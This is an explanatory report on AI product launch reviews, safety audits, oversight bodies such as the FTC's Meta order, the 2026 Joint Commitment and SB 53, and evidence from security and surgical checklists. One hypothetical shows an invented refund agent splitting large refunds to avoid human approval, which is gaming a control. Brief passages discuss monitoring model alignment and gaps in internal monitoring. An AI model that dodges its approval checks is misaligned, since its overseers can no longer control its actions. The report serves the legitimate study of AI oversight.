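| The executives' copy of an evaluation differs from the reviewers' | The document's revision history | Someone corrected a factual error |
| A threshold becomes easier shortly before launch | The requirements stored when the project was funded | The first threshold was unrealistic |
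| Many assessments contain the same sentences | Text-comparison software | The products share a model and its safeguards |
| Several people who raised objections have since left or changed teams | Staff records | They moved in a general reorganisation |
| Reviewers haven't refused or delayed anything for a long time | The log of decisions | Teams fix problems before the review |

The last sign means more when a firm does many reviews. Suppose one product in twenty deserves a refusal or a delay, and reviewers always notice. The chance of finding nothing to refuse or delay in 120 full reviews is only about 0.2%, so a firm that does that many in a year without a refusal or delay should worry. In ten reviews the chance is 60%, so a laboratory that releases ten models a year could have a clean record and a good process.

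Outsiders often can't apply even this simple check. Zico Kolter, who chairs OpenAI's safety committee, said in 2025 that the committee could ask the company to delay a release until certain safeguards were ready. Because the committee's proceedings are confidential, he declined to say whether it had ever had to halt a release or require changes to one (Fortune, 2025). There are good reasons to keep the details of a dangerous model secret, but the committee could publish a yearly count of its delays without revealing them.

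## Checking that approved products meet their requirements

The reviewer approved the refund agent as it was on the day she tested it. After launch, thousands of customers write to it and the engineers keep changing it. For each safeguard, somebody has to check whether it exists in the live product, whether it works in daily use, and whether a later change has undone it.

### Three questions about each safeguard

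Auditors can often use records to determine whether a safeguard exists. The refund team promised that an employee would approve every refund above $200. Suppose the agent pays 9,000 such refunds in its first three months. Software can compare all of them with the list of approvals in a few minutes, so auditors don't need to take a sample. Suppose every one has an approval, but the payment log also shows that 70 customers received two $175 refunds on the same day for the same order. The agent has been splitting some large refunds in half, and no employee saw them. The approval queue exists and the agent technically meets the requirement, but the requirement should have set a limit per order instead of per payment.

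To learn whether the queue works, the auditors have to test the employees who review it. An employee who sees 300 refunds a day, nearly all of them fine, may start to approve them without reading. The auditors could slip 60 false claims into the queue without warning the payments manager. If the employees stop 41 of them, the true share of false claims they catch is probably between 56% and 79%. The launch test could not have measured this, because it only checked that no large refund went out without an approval.

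Later changes are the hardest to follow, partly because the team doesn't make all of them. The laboratory that supplies the underlying model may update it, which can change the agent's behaviour overnight. The contract should require notice of updates, but the firm should also run a small test every night. Suppose the engineers have repaired the agent so that it now refuses 2% of valid claims. Each night, the software gives it 200 new valid claims and raises an alarm if it refuses nine or more. If an update pushes the refusal rate up to 6%, the alarm has an 85% chance of going off on the first night. It will also go off about seven times a year when nothing has changed, which is tolerable.

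### The three lines and "effective challenge"

Banks and many other large companies divide this checking among three groups, known as the three lines. The first line is the team that runs the product and watches it every day. The second is a separate risk function, such as the invented firm's safety office, which sets requirements and tests whether the team meets them. The third is internal audit, which checks whether the other two are doing their jobs and usually reports to a committee of the board.

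For the refund agent, the team would run the nightly test, the safety office would plant the false claims, and internal audit would ask whether the safety office had planted any this year and what happened afterwards. Auditors don't need to repeat the whole test. In its summary of the American bank regulators' guidance on models, the consultancy iason likewise notes that internal audit should evaluate the system for managing model risk, not repeat the work of the people who validate the models.

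Three lines catch more faults than one only if they look at different evidence. Suppose each line notices 70% of serious faults. If their mistakes are independent, only 2.7% of faults get past all three. But if the safety office and the auditors both rely on a monthly report that the refund team writes, the faults that team misses won't be in the report, so 30% get through, the same as with one line.

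The second line also needs enough power to bring about changes. Bank regulators call this "effective challenge", and the Federal Reserve's *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management* treats it as part of managing models soundly. A bank's models include the statistical tools that score borrowers. iason's summary describes effective challenge as independent, expert review with enough authority to influence changes to the model. A colleague who shares the team's bonus isn't independent, a lawyer who can't read test results isn't an expert, and an outside expert has no authority if nobody has to answer their memos.

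On 17 April 2026, the three federal bank regulators replaced the 2011 guidance that made the phrase "effective challenge" well known. The new version keeps effective challenge but is weaker in two respects. According to *Model Risk Management* (2026), a bulletin from the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, the guidance sets no enforceable standards, and supervisors won't criticize a bank merely for departing from it. KPMG's *Model Risk Management* (2026) adds that supervisors can still object when poor risk management is linked to unsafe practices or a breach of law.

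The new version also leaves out generative AI and AI agents, which the regulators call "novel and rapidly evolving". A bank that bought the refund agent would find no instructions for it in the guidance. The regulators plan to ask for information about banks' use of such systems, so they may fill this gap later. The guidance never covered technology companies, but the idea behind it is still useful to them.

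The Federal Reserve's guidance also warns that models can fail together when they share data, assumptions or methods. If 150 of the firm's 400 AI products use the same filter, the safety office should test the filter itself and keep a list of everything that depends on it, because 150 separate reviews could all let the same flaw through. Under the guidance, banks also remain responsible for checking models they buy from others, even when the supplier reveals little about how the models work. Likewise, the refund team remains responsible for customers' complaints about its product, even when the fault lies in the laboratory's model.

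### How many launches to re-check

The third line also has to check whether products were sorted correctly by risk. The invented firm sends 1,080 launches a year through the light route. Nine of these should have had a full review, but nobody at the firm knows how many there are or which ones. Internal audit can re-review a random sample of launches, but it has to decide how large the sample should be.

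If the auditors pick 305, each misrouted launch has a 305 in 1,080 chance of being among them, or about 28%, and so a 72% chance of escaping. The chance that all nine escape is roughly 0.72 multiplied by itself nine times, which is about 5%. The exact calculation allows for the fact that the auditors never pick the same launch twice:

(775/1080) × (774/1079) × (773/1078) × … × (767/1072) ≈ 0.0498

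Each of the nine fractions corresponds to one misrouted launch, and 775 is the number of launches the auditors leave out. The auditors therefore have just over a 95% chance of finding at least one misrouted launch. If they checked 304 launches, the chance would be just under 95%.

On average, the auditors would find only two or three of the nine misrouted launches and leave the rest in use. To have a 95% chance of finding all nine, they would have to check 1,074 of the 1,080 launches, which would nearly eliminate the light route. A random audit is better suited to measuring how well the sorting works than to correcting its mistakes, though even the measurement is rough. If the auditors found three misrouted launches among the 305 they checked, the best estimate for the whole route would be about 11, but the true number could easily be as low as four or nearly as high as 30.

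The auditors only have to decide whether each launch took the right route. They can do most of that in perhaps four hours, by using the product and comparing the team's answers with the firm's access records. Checking 305 launches this way would take 1,220 hours. Giving each launch the full 60 hours would take 18,300 hours, or more than twelve reviewers, about twice as many as the firm employs for its ordinary reviews. The shorter check will miss some cases, however. If auditors recognise a misrouted product only 80% of the time, the chance of finding at least one drops from 95% to 90%, and they would need to check about 380 launches to restore it.

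They can usually do better by starting with the launches that look most dangerous. Suppose software ranks all 1,080 launches by apparent danger, and six of the nine misrouted ones are in the top 100.

| What the auditors check | Launches | Hours | Chance of finding at least one | Average number found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A small random sample | 54 | 216 | 37% | 0.5 |
| A large random sample | 305 | 1,220 | 95% | 2.5 |
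| The 100 that look riskiest | 100 | 400 | Certain | 6 |
| The same 100, plus 60 at random from the others | 160 | 640 | Certain | 6.2 |

These figures assume that the auditors recognise every misrouted launch they look at. Checking the 100 riskiest-looking launches takes a third of the work of checking the large random sample and finds more than twice as many misrouted ones. If the ranking is useless, the firm still doesn't lose much, because those 100 launches are as good as a random 100 and have a 58% chance of including at least one of the nine misrouted launches.

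The ranking does harm if it relies on the same wrong answers that sent products down the light route. If a team wrongly wrote on its form that its product shows no personal details, software that ranks products by their forms will rate that product as safe again. The ranking should therefore draw on the firm's own access records and on customer complaints. The 60 random checks find few misrouted launches, as the last row shows, but the firm needs them to learn what its ranking misses.

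When auditors find a problem, they should search for other cases of it. For example, if one team avoided a full review by calling its product "a help tool", the auditors should look up every other form with similar wording before they draw another random sample.

### The privacy order on Facebook

All three lines work for the firm, and a chief executive can ignore them. The most demanding outside check on a large technology company's launches is the US Federal Trade Commission's privacy order on Facebook, now called Meta. A federal court approved the underlying $5 billion settlement in April 2020, according to the FTC's *Frequently Asked Questions about the Proposed Changes to the 2020 Privacy Order*. The order provides evidence about how outsiders can supervise launch reviews, but it concerns privacy rather than AI safety and doesn't cover funding.

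The order requires Facebook to review the privacy risks of every new or changed product before launch and to record its decisions. Meta's risk reviews, which it has since partly automated, grew partly out of this requirement. Mark Zuckerberg, the chief executive, and the company's compliance officers must each certify to the FTC every quarter that the privacy programme meets the order's terms, and a false certificate exposes them personally to civil and criminal penalties. A committee of independent directors oversees the programme. An outside assessor, whom the FTC can approve or remove, examines it every two years and must gather evidence independently instead of relying mainly on what managers say.

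That last rule addresses the weakness of having all three lines rely on the same report. The personal certificates address executives who avoid finding out about problems. Zuckerberg can't know the details of every change to Instagram, so he has a strong reason to make his subordinates certify their own parts before he signs. The invented firm could easily do the same by having each division head sign a quarterly statement listing the safeguards tested and the results.

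In 2023 the FTC said that the assessor had identified several gaps and weaknesses in Meta's privacy programme, and that these posed substantial risks to the public. Meta disagrees, and a spokesperson called the allegations about its programme "without merit" (MediaPost, *Meta Can't Halt FTC Bid To Restrict Use Of Teens' Data*). Outsiders can't easily judge how serious the gaps were, because the public copy of the FTC's *Commission Order to Show Cause*, which sets out the agency's case, is redacted. Still, the earlier order made someone outside the company examine the programme, and that person reported faults to an agency with the power to act.

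The FTC then proposed to bar Meta from releasing any new product or service until the assessor confirmed that its privacy programme had no weaknesses, according to MediaPost's *Court Revives Meta Challenge To Proposed FTC Privacy Restrictions*. This would be close to requiring outside approval for launches. The agency also wanted to stop Meta from using minors' data to target advertising.

Such a gate would be powerful, but it would also stop launches unrelated to the fault. If the invented firm faced the same rule, and an assessor needed three weeks to confirm that the firm had repaired one fault, about 70 launches would have to wait, even changes to the colour of a settings menu. An assessor may also hesitate to make an adverse finding that will stop every launch at a company. A rule that stopped only the launches that depend on the faulty part would be easier to use, which would make the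 threat of using it more credible.

Nobody knows how the gate would work, because it has never taken effect. The FTC voted 3–0 in 2023 to begin the proceeding, but that only gave Meta the chance to argue against the changes. Meta went to court instead, where a judge ruled that he had no jurisdiction over the dispute. A separate suit to stop the agency also failed (*Meta loses court bid seeking to stop FTC from reopening privacy order*, The Record). In January 2025 the agency decided that it had the authority to change the order (*Commission Decision Regarding Section 5(b) Modification Authority*, FTC, 2025).

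Four months later an appeals court revived Meta's first challenge, according to Bloomberg Law's *Court Revives Facebook Challenge to FTC Settlement Revision* (2025). In April 2026 the government asked the court to reject Meta's renewed motion (MLex, *US asks court to reject Meta’s renewed attempt to stop reopening*, 2026). Meta's lawyer has since argued before a judge in Washington that his court alone, not the FTC, has jurisdiction over the settlement, according to Law360's *Meta Says DC Fed. Court Has Oversight Of FTC Settlement*.

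More than three years after the proposal, the two sides are still arguing about who may change the order, and Meta can launch products without the assessor's confirmation. An AI product can go through dozens of versions in that time. A regulator that wants the power to stop launches should write it into the first order, when the company is eager to settle.

### The Joint Commitment of September 2026

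Frontier laboratories have accepted a looser form of outside checking. On 29 September 2026, President Trump and leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and SpaceX signed a one-page "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities". Microsoft and Amazon are not among the signatories. As quoted in Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety*, it has four layers:

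1. Each company monitors its models' abilities and alignment during training and deployment, including their potential for cyberattacks and biological or chemical harm, and makes sure that they don't hack into systems.
2. An internal team makes sure that these controls work and that somebody fixes any problems.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator assesses whether the controls work.
4. A committee of independent directors oversees the work and receives reports from the other three layers.

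This is close to the banks' three lines of defense, with an outside auditor in place of internal audit. Because the first layer covers training as well as release, an auditor could examine a model long before it becomes a product. The layers don't cover how a company divides its money and chips.

At a meeting with the administration's AI task force on 3 December, the signatories agreed to form the internal team, hire the auditor and announce a plan for their technical controls by the end of 2026, and to have minimum standards for the controls in place by 31 January 2027. A Reuters report in the Jerusalem Post, *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, adds that each company "will aim to" have its board committee review compliance by the January date. Stan (2026) points out in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that the pledges remain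 voluntary and that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

The order of the dates is awkward because a company may hire its auditor a month before it has any minimum standards to audit. This could be useful if the auditor helps make the standards testable. But the company could also write standards it already knows it meets and have the auditor confirm them.

The agreement is also weak on enforcement. Trump called it "morally binding", but the companies and the White House announced no means of enforcing it, according to Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*. The News International's *Can Trump's voluntary AI safety agreement be enforced?* (2026) found no stated consequences for a company that ignores it. In October the task force told laboratories to report incidents and warned that "a failure to take responsibility will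 not be tolerated" (Stan, 2026, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*). Such a warning can matter to companies that depend on the government's goodwill, but they can't tell in advance what the consequences of a failure would be.

Supporters see the agreement as a first step. *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026) reports that Zuckerberg called it "a start" and that its text includes the line "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws". *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution* (Londono, 2026), a post for the libertarian Cato Institute, calls the agreement in many ways a positive step that leaves other questions unanswered. Alex Pascal, who directs Harvard's Berkman Klein Center, disagrees. In remarks quoted by Duball, he says the only way to reduce the risks is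 through legal liability, regulation and a fundamental change in the race between developers.

A company under pressure can quietly drop a voluntary promise, as OpenAI's 2023 pledge of computing power shows. But the dates make some failures visible. In January 2027, anyone can ask each of the six companies to name its auditor, and a company without one will have trouble avoiding the question. It will be much harder for outsiders to learn whether the auditor saw anything important.

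### What California makes companies disclose

California's frontier AI law, SB 53, gives written promises some legal force. A large frontier developer must publish a framework explaining how it manages catastrophic risks. The framework must cover how the company reviews its risk assessments before deciding to release a model or use one extensively internally, and how its internal governance ensures that staff follow these procedures. When the company releases a model, it must also summarise its assessments and say how much outside evaluators were involved. It must report serious incidents to the state, and it may not punish employees who report serious dangers.

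*Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on how California should implement the law, explains the reasoning behind the law. Because companies know the most about their own models, the state trusts them to design their safeguards and disclose the evidence, and gives government bodies ways to verify their claims. The law is also meant to produce evidence for better rules later. New York and Illinois have adopted similar frameworks. Several contributors to the report now work for Anthropic, OpenAI or the California office that receives incident reports, so they know the subject well but also have some stake in the law's success.

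The best argument for relying on SB 53 is that a company can break the law by breaking its own published framework, for example by skipping an independent review after promising one before each release. An employee who reports the skipped review has legal protection. The Joint Commitment has no equivalent. A published framework also lets journalists and rivals notice when a company weakens a rule.

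The same design lets each company decide how much it can be held to. A company will almost never break a framework that says "senior leaders consider the evidence before release," but it might break one that promises 3,000 tests and a named approver if it runs only 2,900 tests. The company that makes specific promises therefore takes the greater legal risk, and its lawyers will notice. The maximum penalty is $1 million for each violation, less than 1% of the cost of the $144 million training run described earlier, although bad publicity might cost much more. The law also doesn't require an independent audit. The July 2026 version of a federal bill would require one every year, according to the Office of Rep. Trahan's *FRONTIER Act Section-by-Section* (2026), but Congress hasn't passed it.

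California could reduce the first problem by requiring more detail. Singer and colleagues count the required level of detail among the early choices that will shape how the law works for years. The state could have companies specify in their frameworks which post can stop a release, what evidence the person in that post must see, and how long they have to read it, none of which would reveal how to build a dangerous model.

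The public can't learn from disclosure alone whether a control works, because a company may describe a monitor in good faith even though it misses half of what it should catch. In October 2026, METR found gaps in OpenAI's internal monitoring, which suggests that outsiders with enough access can find faults that a published framework wouldn't reveal.

An auditor's ability to check approved products depends largely on her contract. It should let her choose which launches to examine, test live products without warning, and speak to engineers without their managers present. The board should hire her and approve her fee, for the same reason that a product team shouldn't pay its own reviewers. She should have the right to publish a short conclusion even if the company dislikes it, after a fixed period for fixing anything criminals could exploit. The contract should also run for several years, because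 an auditor who faces renewal every year has a reason to be lenient.

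## What is known about whether approval rules reduce harm

A search found no study that measured AI harms at a company before and after it adopted approval gates, though a company may have done one without publishing it. *Post-Deployment Accountability in AI Governance* (2026) examines 480 AI incidents from a public database and says it remains unclear whether accountability mechanisms work when AI systems cause harm. Its sample contains only failures that became public, so it can't show how many failures a review prevented. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (2026) found that organisations define, classify and report incidents differently, which would also make it difficult to compare companies by their incidents.

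The closest evidence comes from software security and surgery, where people have counted flaws, complications and deaths before and after new checks. This evidence covers checks on the work itself or on its release, but does not cover withholding funding.

### Microsoft's compulsory security process

In July 2004 Microsoft launched its Security Development Lifecycle (SDL), a set of compulsory security steps for writing software, after trying parts of it for about two years. According to *The Trustworthy Computing Security Development Lifecycle* (Lipner and Howard, 2005), a central security team gives each product team an adviser during planning. The engineers take yearly training, work out how an attacker might get in, and check their code with scanning tools and by hand.

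The central team carries out a Final Security Review two to six months before the software is finished. The product team completes a questionnaire and an interview. Reviewers look again at bugs first marked as security problems and later dismissed, and for major versions they also try to break into the software.

Windows Server 2003 was Microsoft's first operating system built with most of these steps. The company issued 24 security bulletins for it, compared with 62 for its predecessor, Windows 2000, according to eWeek's *Microsoft Claims Security Win with New Development Rules*. Microsoft counted 63% fewer critical or important vulnerabilities in the first year after release.

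The gap between 62 and 24 bulletins is too wide to be luck, but it could have several causes. The two systems differed in other ways, and the number of flaws that outsiders report depends on how hard they look. Microsoft had no formal severity ratings when it released Windows 2000, so it rated that system's bulletins afterwards. Its bulletins for all products fell from 72 in 2002 to 51 in 2003 and 45 in 2004, so most of the drop came before the SDL was compulsory. Early trials of the SDL may explain that earlier drop, but Microsoft had no similar group of products made without the new steps for comparison.

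Even if the SDL caused the whole improvement, the final review might have contributed little to it. Microsoft's security team thought the most valuable step was threat modelling, in which engineers list possible attacks while they design the software. If the break-in tests at the end found many flaws, the team took this as a sign that earlier work had failed. This supports setting requirements early. However, the final review did significantly change the default settings of Windows Server 2003.

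Lipner and Howard call it "premature" to make conclusive claims about the SDL, although they also conclude that it is effective. Microsoft's *A Decade of SDL* reports that an outside researcher, Dan Kaminsky, found significantly fewer vulnerabilities when he fed malformed input to Microsoft's software. Tests like his are better evidence than bulletins, because the tester can search each version equally hard. But neither measures harm, which depends on how widely criminals exploit the flaws as well as how many there are.

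### Trained volunteers at AWS

AWS security reviewers must check every product before launch, and they couldn't keep up with the number of new products. AWS therefore trained volunteers in the product teams, called Security Guardians, to check each team's submission before it reached the reviewers. In 2023 AWS reported that reviews were producing 22.5% fewer medium- or high-severity findings and taking about 26.9% less time.

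AWS measured its own results and gives no starting numbers, time period or comparison group. It also counted problems found during the review, not after launch. Fewer findings could mean the products had fewer flaws, or the reviewers had less time to find them. If the second figure refers to hours of work, reviewers found about 6% more problems per hour than before, which doesn't show that the products had fewer flaws. Teams with a volunteer may also have cared more about security from the start. Since every product went through the review with or without a Guardian, the figures can't show what the review itself achieves.

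### Evidence against formal approval

DORA is a research programme on how organisations build and release software. Its *Streamlining change approval* reports 2019 research that found no evidence that formal approval by people outside the team led to fewer failed changes. Formal approval did slow teams down, and they then released larger batches of changes less often, which tends to be riskier. DORA recommends that colleagues review each other's changes and that software test them automatically.

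This is a good reason not to send every small change to a committee. But DORA observes that organisations often add approvals after failures. The organisations with the worst problems may therefore have the most approvals, which would hide any benefit. A failed change is also usually a fault that engineers notice quickly, such as a crash, rather than the slower harm an AI product can do. DORA's results are more favourable to automatic checks. *Accelerate State of DevOps 2022* found early evidence that scanning software for known weaknesses before release leaves fewer vulnerabilities in the live product.

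### The surgical checklist

Surgery has much better data. The World Health Organization's surgical checklist works like a gate, because the team pauses before the anaesthetic, before the first cut and before the patient leaves the operating room, and confirms aloud facts such as the patient's identity, the place to cut, and whether the patient has had antibiotics.

In *A Surgical Safety Checklist to Reduce Morbidity and Mortality*, Haynes, Weiser and colleagues (2009) tested a checklist in eight hospitals, from Seattle to Ifakara in Tanzania. They followed 3,733 patients before the hospitals introduced the checklist and 3,955 afterwards. The results were so good that thousands of hospitals adopted it.

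Ontario's government required hospitals to report publicly how often they used a surgical safety checklist. *Introduction of Surgical Safety Checklists in Ontario, Canada* (Urbach, Govindarajan and colleagues, 2014) compared the three months before the checklist was introduced with the three months after at 101 hospitals, covering more than 200,000 operations.

In a third study, *Effect of the World Health Organization Checklist on Patient Outcomes*, Haugen, Søfteland and colleagues introduced the checklist to five surgical specialties at two Norwegian hospitals, one specialty at a time in random order.

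| Study | Deaths before | Deaths after | Complications before | Complications after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Haynes and colleagues, eight hospitals | 1.5% | 0.8% | 11.0% | 7.0% |
| Urbach and colleagues, Ontario | 0.71% | 0.65% (not significant) | 3.86% | 3.82% (not significant) |
| Haugen and colleagues, Norway | 1.6% | 1.0% (not significant) | 19.9% | 11.5% |

The studies covered different operations and counted complications differently, so only the changes within each row are comparable.

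### Why Ontario saw so little change

Many Ontario teams may have ticked the boxes on the checklist without doing the steps. The hospitals reported using it in at least 98% of operations, but nobody checked those reports. In *When checklists work and when they don't*, Atul Gawande notes that British hospitals also reported almost universal use, while observers saw staff follow the critical parts in only 9% of cases. Gawande helped develop the checklist and worked on the 2009 study, so he has a stake in whether it works.

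Lucian Leape, a patient-safety expert who wrote an editorial on the Ontario study, also blamed the way hospitals introduced the checklist. In PSNet's *In Conversation With… Lucian Leape, MD* (2015), he contrasted Ontario with a successful Michigan project to reduce infections. In Michigan, each hospital's chief executive had to sign a commitment to take part, and staff spent five months on training and data collection before they began.

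Gawande also argues that the Ontario study was too small and ended too early. In a programme at American veterans' hospitals, deaths took three months to begin falling. The Ontario result is compatible with anything from a 20% fall in the odds of death to a 3% rise. A 20% fall would have meant about 150 fewer deaths in three months, so the study could have missed a large benefit. But it makes it very unlikely that the checklist halved deaths in Ontario, as it seemed to do in the eight hospitals.

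Ontario may also have had less room to improve. In the Ontario study, covered in PSNet's *Introduction of surgical safety checklists in Ontario, Canada* (2014), the death rate before the checklist was introduced was 0.71%. This was already below the 0.8% that Haynes and colleagues recorded after introducing theirs, partly because about 61% of the Ontario operations were outpatient procedures, compared with about 10% in the eight hospitals Haynes and colleagues studied.

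The last explanation is that the first study exaggerated the benefit. It had no comparison group, and people often work more carefully when they know researchers are watching. Haynes and colleagues found that the improvement didn't depend on whether an observer was in the room, but staff knew about the study either way. Urbach and colleagues add that hospitals with good results are more likely to publish them. *Postoperative Adverse Events Inconsistently Improved*, a review of 25 checklist studies, found that complications after surgery did not consistently fall.

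The Norwegian trial is evidence that the checklist reduces harm, though the trial has faults. Its main comparison left out operations in which staff skipped part of the checklist, and orthopaedic operations were 33% of the group without the checklist but 55% of the group with it. The benefit remained when the researchers adjusted for such differences. Complications fell by 8.4 percentage points in the main comparison and by 7.5 points when the researchers counted every operation. *Causal Analysis of World Health Organization's Surgical Safety Checklist Implementation Quality* (Haugen, Wæhle and colleagues, 2019), a later analysis, suggests how the checklist worked at one of the hospitals. The share of patients who got antibiotics before the first cut rose from 54.5% to 63.1%, and surgical infections fell from 7.4% to 3.6%.

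Scotland's surgical death rate also fell faster while hospitals were introducing a safety checklist. According to *The Role of WHO Surgical Checklists in Reducing Postoperative Adverse Outcomes*, the rate was falling by 0.003 percentage points a year before the checklist and by 0.069 points a year during its introduction. Patients who didn't have surgery showed no such improvement. The checklist was part of a wider safety programme, so it can't be credited with the whole improvement.

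The checklist probably helps when teams use it properly, but a government order backed by self-reported figures, like Ontario's, doesn't ensure that they will. An AI company that makes its product teams fill in a safety form and then counts the forms has much the same problem.

### What companies' own figures leave out

AI companies mostly publish figures that, like Ontario's 98%, measure activity rather than harm. The number of employees trained, or Microsoft's count of reviews, could double without preventing any injuries. This is partly why the review-board members whom Hadley and colleagues interviewed found success hard to define.

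The number of faults reviewers find is more informative, but engineers might have caught some of those faults anyway, and others would never have hurt anyone. The harm a review prevents is the difference between the harm that happened and the harm that would have happened without the review, and a company can observe only the harm that happened.

Incident counts alone can't show whether an approval rule reduces harm. Suppose a company has 30 incidents in 1,000 launches before it adopts a rule and 36 in 1,800 launches afterwards. Incidents rose by 20%, but the rate per launch fell by a third. Neither figure shows what the rule did, because the company may also have switched to a better model that year or started to record incidents it used to ignore.

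### A test that a large firm could run

A large firm could test whether approval rules reduce harm by copying the Norwegian trial's stepped-wedge design, in which groups adopt a new rule at different dates, in random order, until all have it. Haugen and colleagues recommend this design when it would be wrong to withhold or withdraw a measure that probably helps, or when an organisation can't introduce it everywhere at once.

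Suppose the invented firm wants to know whether the 1,080 launches a year on its light route need an extra independent check. It divides its 400 teams into five groups of 80, keeping teams that share engineers together, and draws lots for the order in which the groups start using the check. High-risk products keep their full review throughout, so the trial doesn't expose anyone to a known danger.

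| Group | Quarter 1 | Quarter 2 | Quarter 3 | Quarter 4 | Quarter 5 | Quarter 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First drawn | Old rule | New check | New check | New check | New check | New check |
| Second | Old rule | Old rule | New check | New check | New check | New check |
| Third | Old rule | Old rule | Old rule | New check | New check | New check |
| Fourth | Old rule | Old rule | Old rule | Old rule | New check | New check |
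| Fifth | Old rule | Old rule | Old rule | Old rule | Old rule | New check |

In quarter 3, two groups have the new check and three don't, but all five work in the same market and can use the same generation of models. Comparing groups within the same quarter therefore separates the effect of the check from general progress, which wasn't possible with Microsoft's figures for Windows. Because the order is random, the most careful teams can't volunteer to go first.

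The firm should compare incidents, delays and defects found after launch. It has to define all three before the trial begins. Inspectors should search every product equally hard without knowing which rule applied to it. Otherwise, teams with the new check might report more problems only because they had become more alert. A launch that skips the check should still count with its group, because a rule is less useful if people evade it.

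Defects are the most practical main measure because they are common. Over six quarters, the trial would cover about 1,620 launches, half of them with the new check. If 30% of launches have a significant defect under the old rule and the check halves that, the firm would almost certainly detect the difference. Serious incidents are much rarer. If the check cuts them from 2% of launches to 1%, the firm would expect about 16 incidents without the check and 8 with it, and would have less than an even chance of distinguishing that drop from luck. A reliable answer on incidents would require at least 4,600 launches. That would take one firm more than four years, but several companies could get there sooner if they agreed on definitions and combined their results.

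The inspections would take the most time. At four hours each, they would total 6,480 hours over eighteen months, or the working time of almost three reviewers.

To measure delay, the firm should record the days between a team's request for approval and its launch. It should also track products that never launch, since a check could seem to reduce defects by discouraging teams from finishing anything difficult. It should record the size of each release too, because teams may respond to a slow check by combining changes into larger releases, as DORA found. The firm should decide in advance what result would justify the check, for example at least a quarter fewer defects with an average delay of no more than three days.

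The users of these products haven't agreed to take part in an experiment. In Norway, an ethics committee treated the checklist trial as an improvement to the service and didn't require patients' consent. *Developing a framework for the ethical design and conduct of pragmatic trials* discusses whether such trials should count as research, which would normally subject them to stricter rules. An AI firm should at least have someone outside the product teams watch the results and end the trial early if one group's customers are clearly worse off.

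The same design could test a funding gate, but it would take longer because the refund team launches ten months after it gets its money. The firm would have to assign the rule when teams submit proposals, then wait about a year for the first useful results. A frontier laboratory that releases ten models a year has far too few releases to divide into groups. It could still randomise the order in which its research teams adopt a new rule for small training runs, and compare how often their models do something forbidden.
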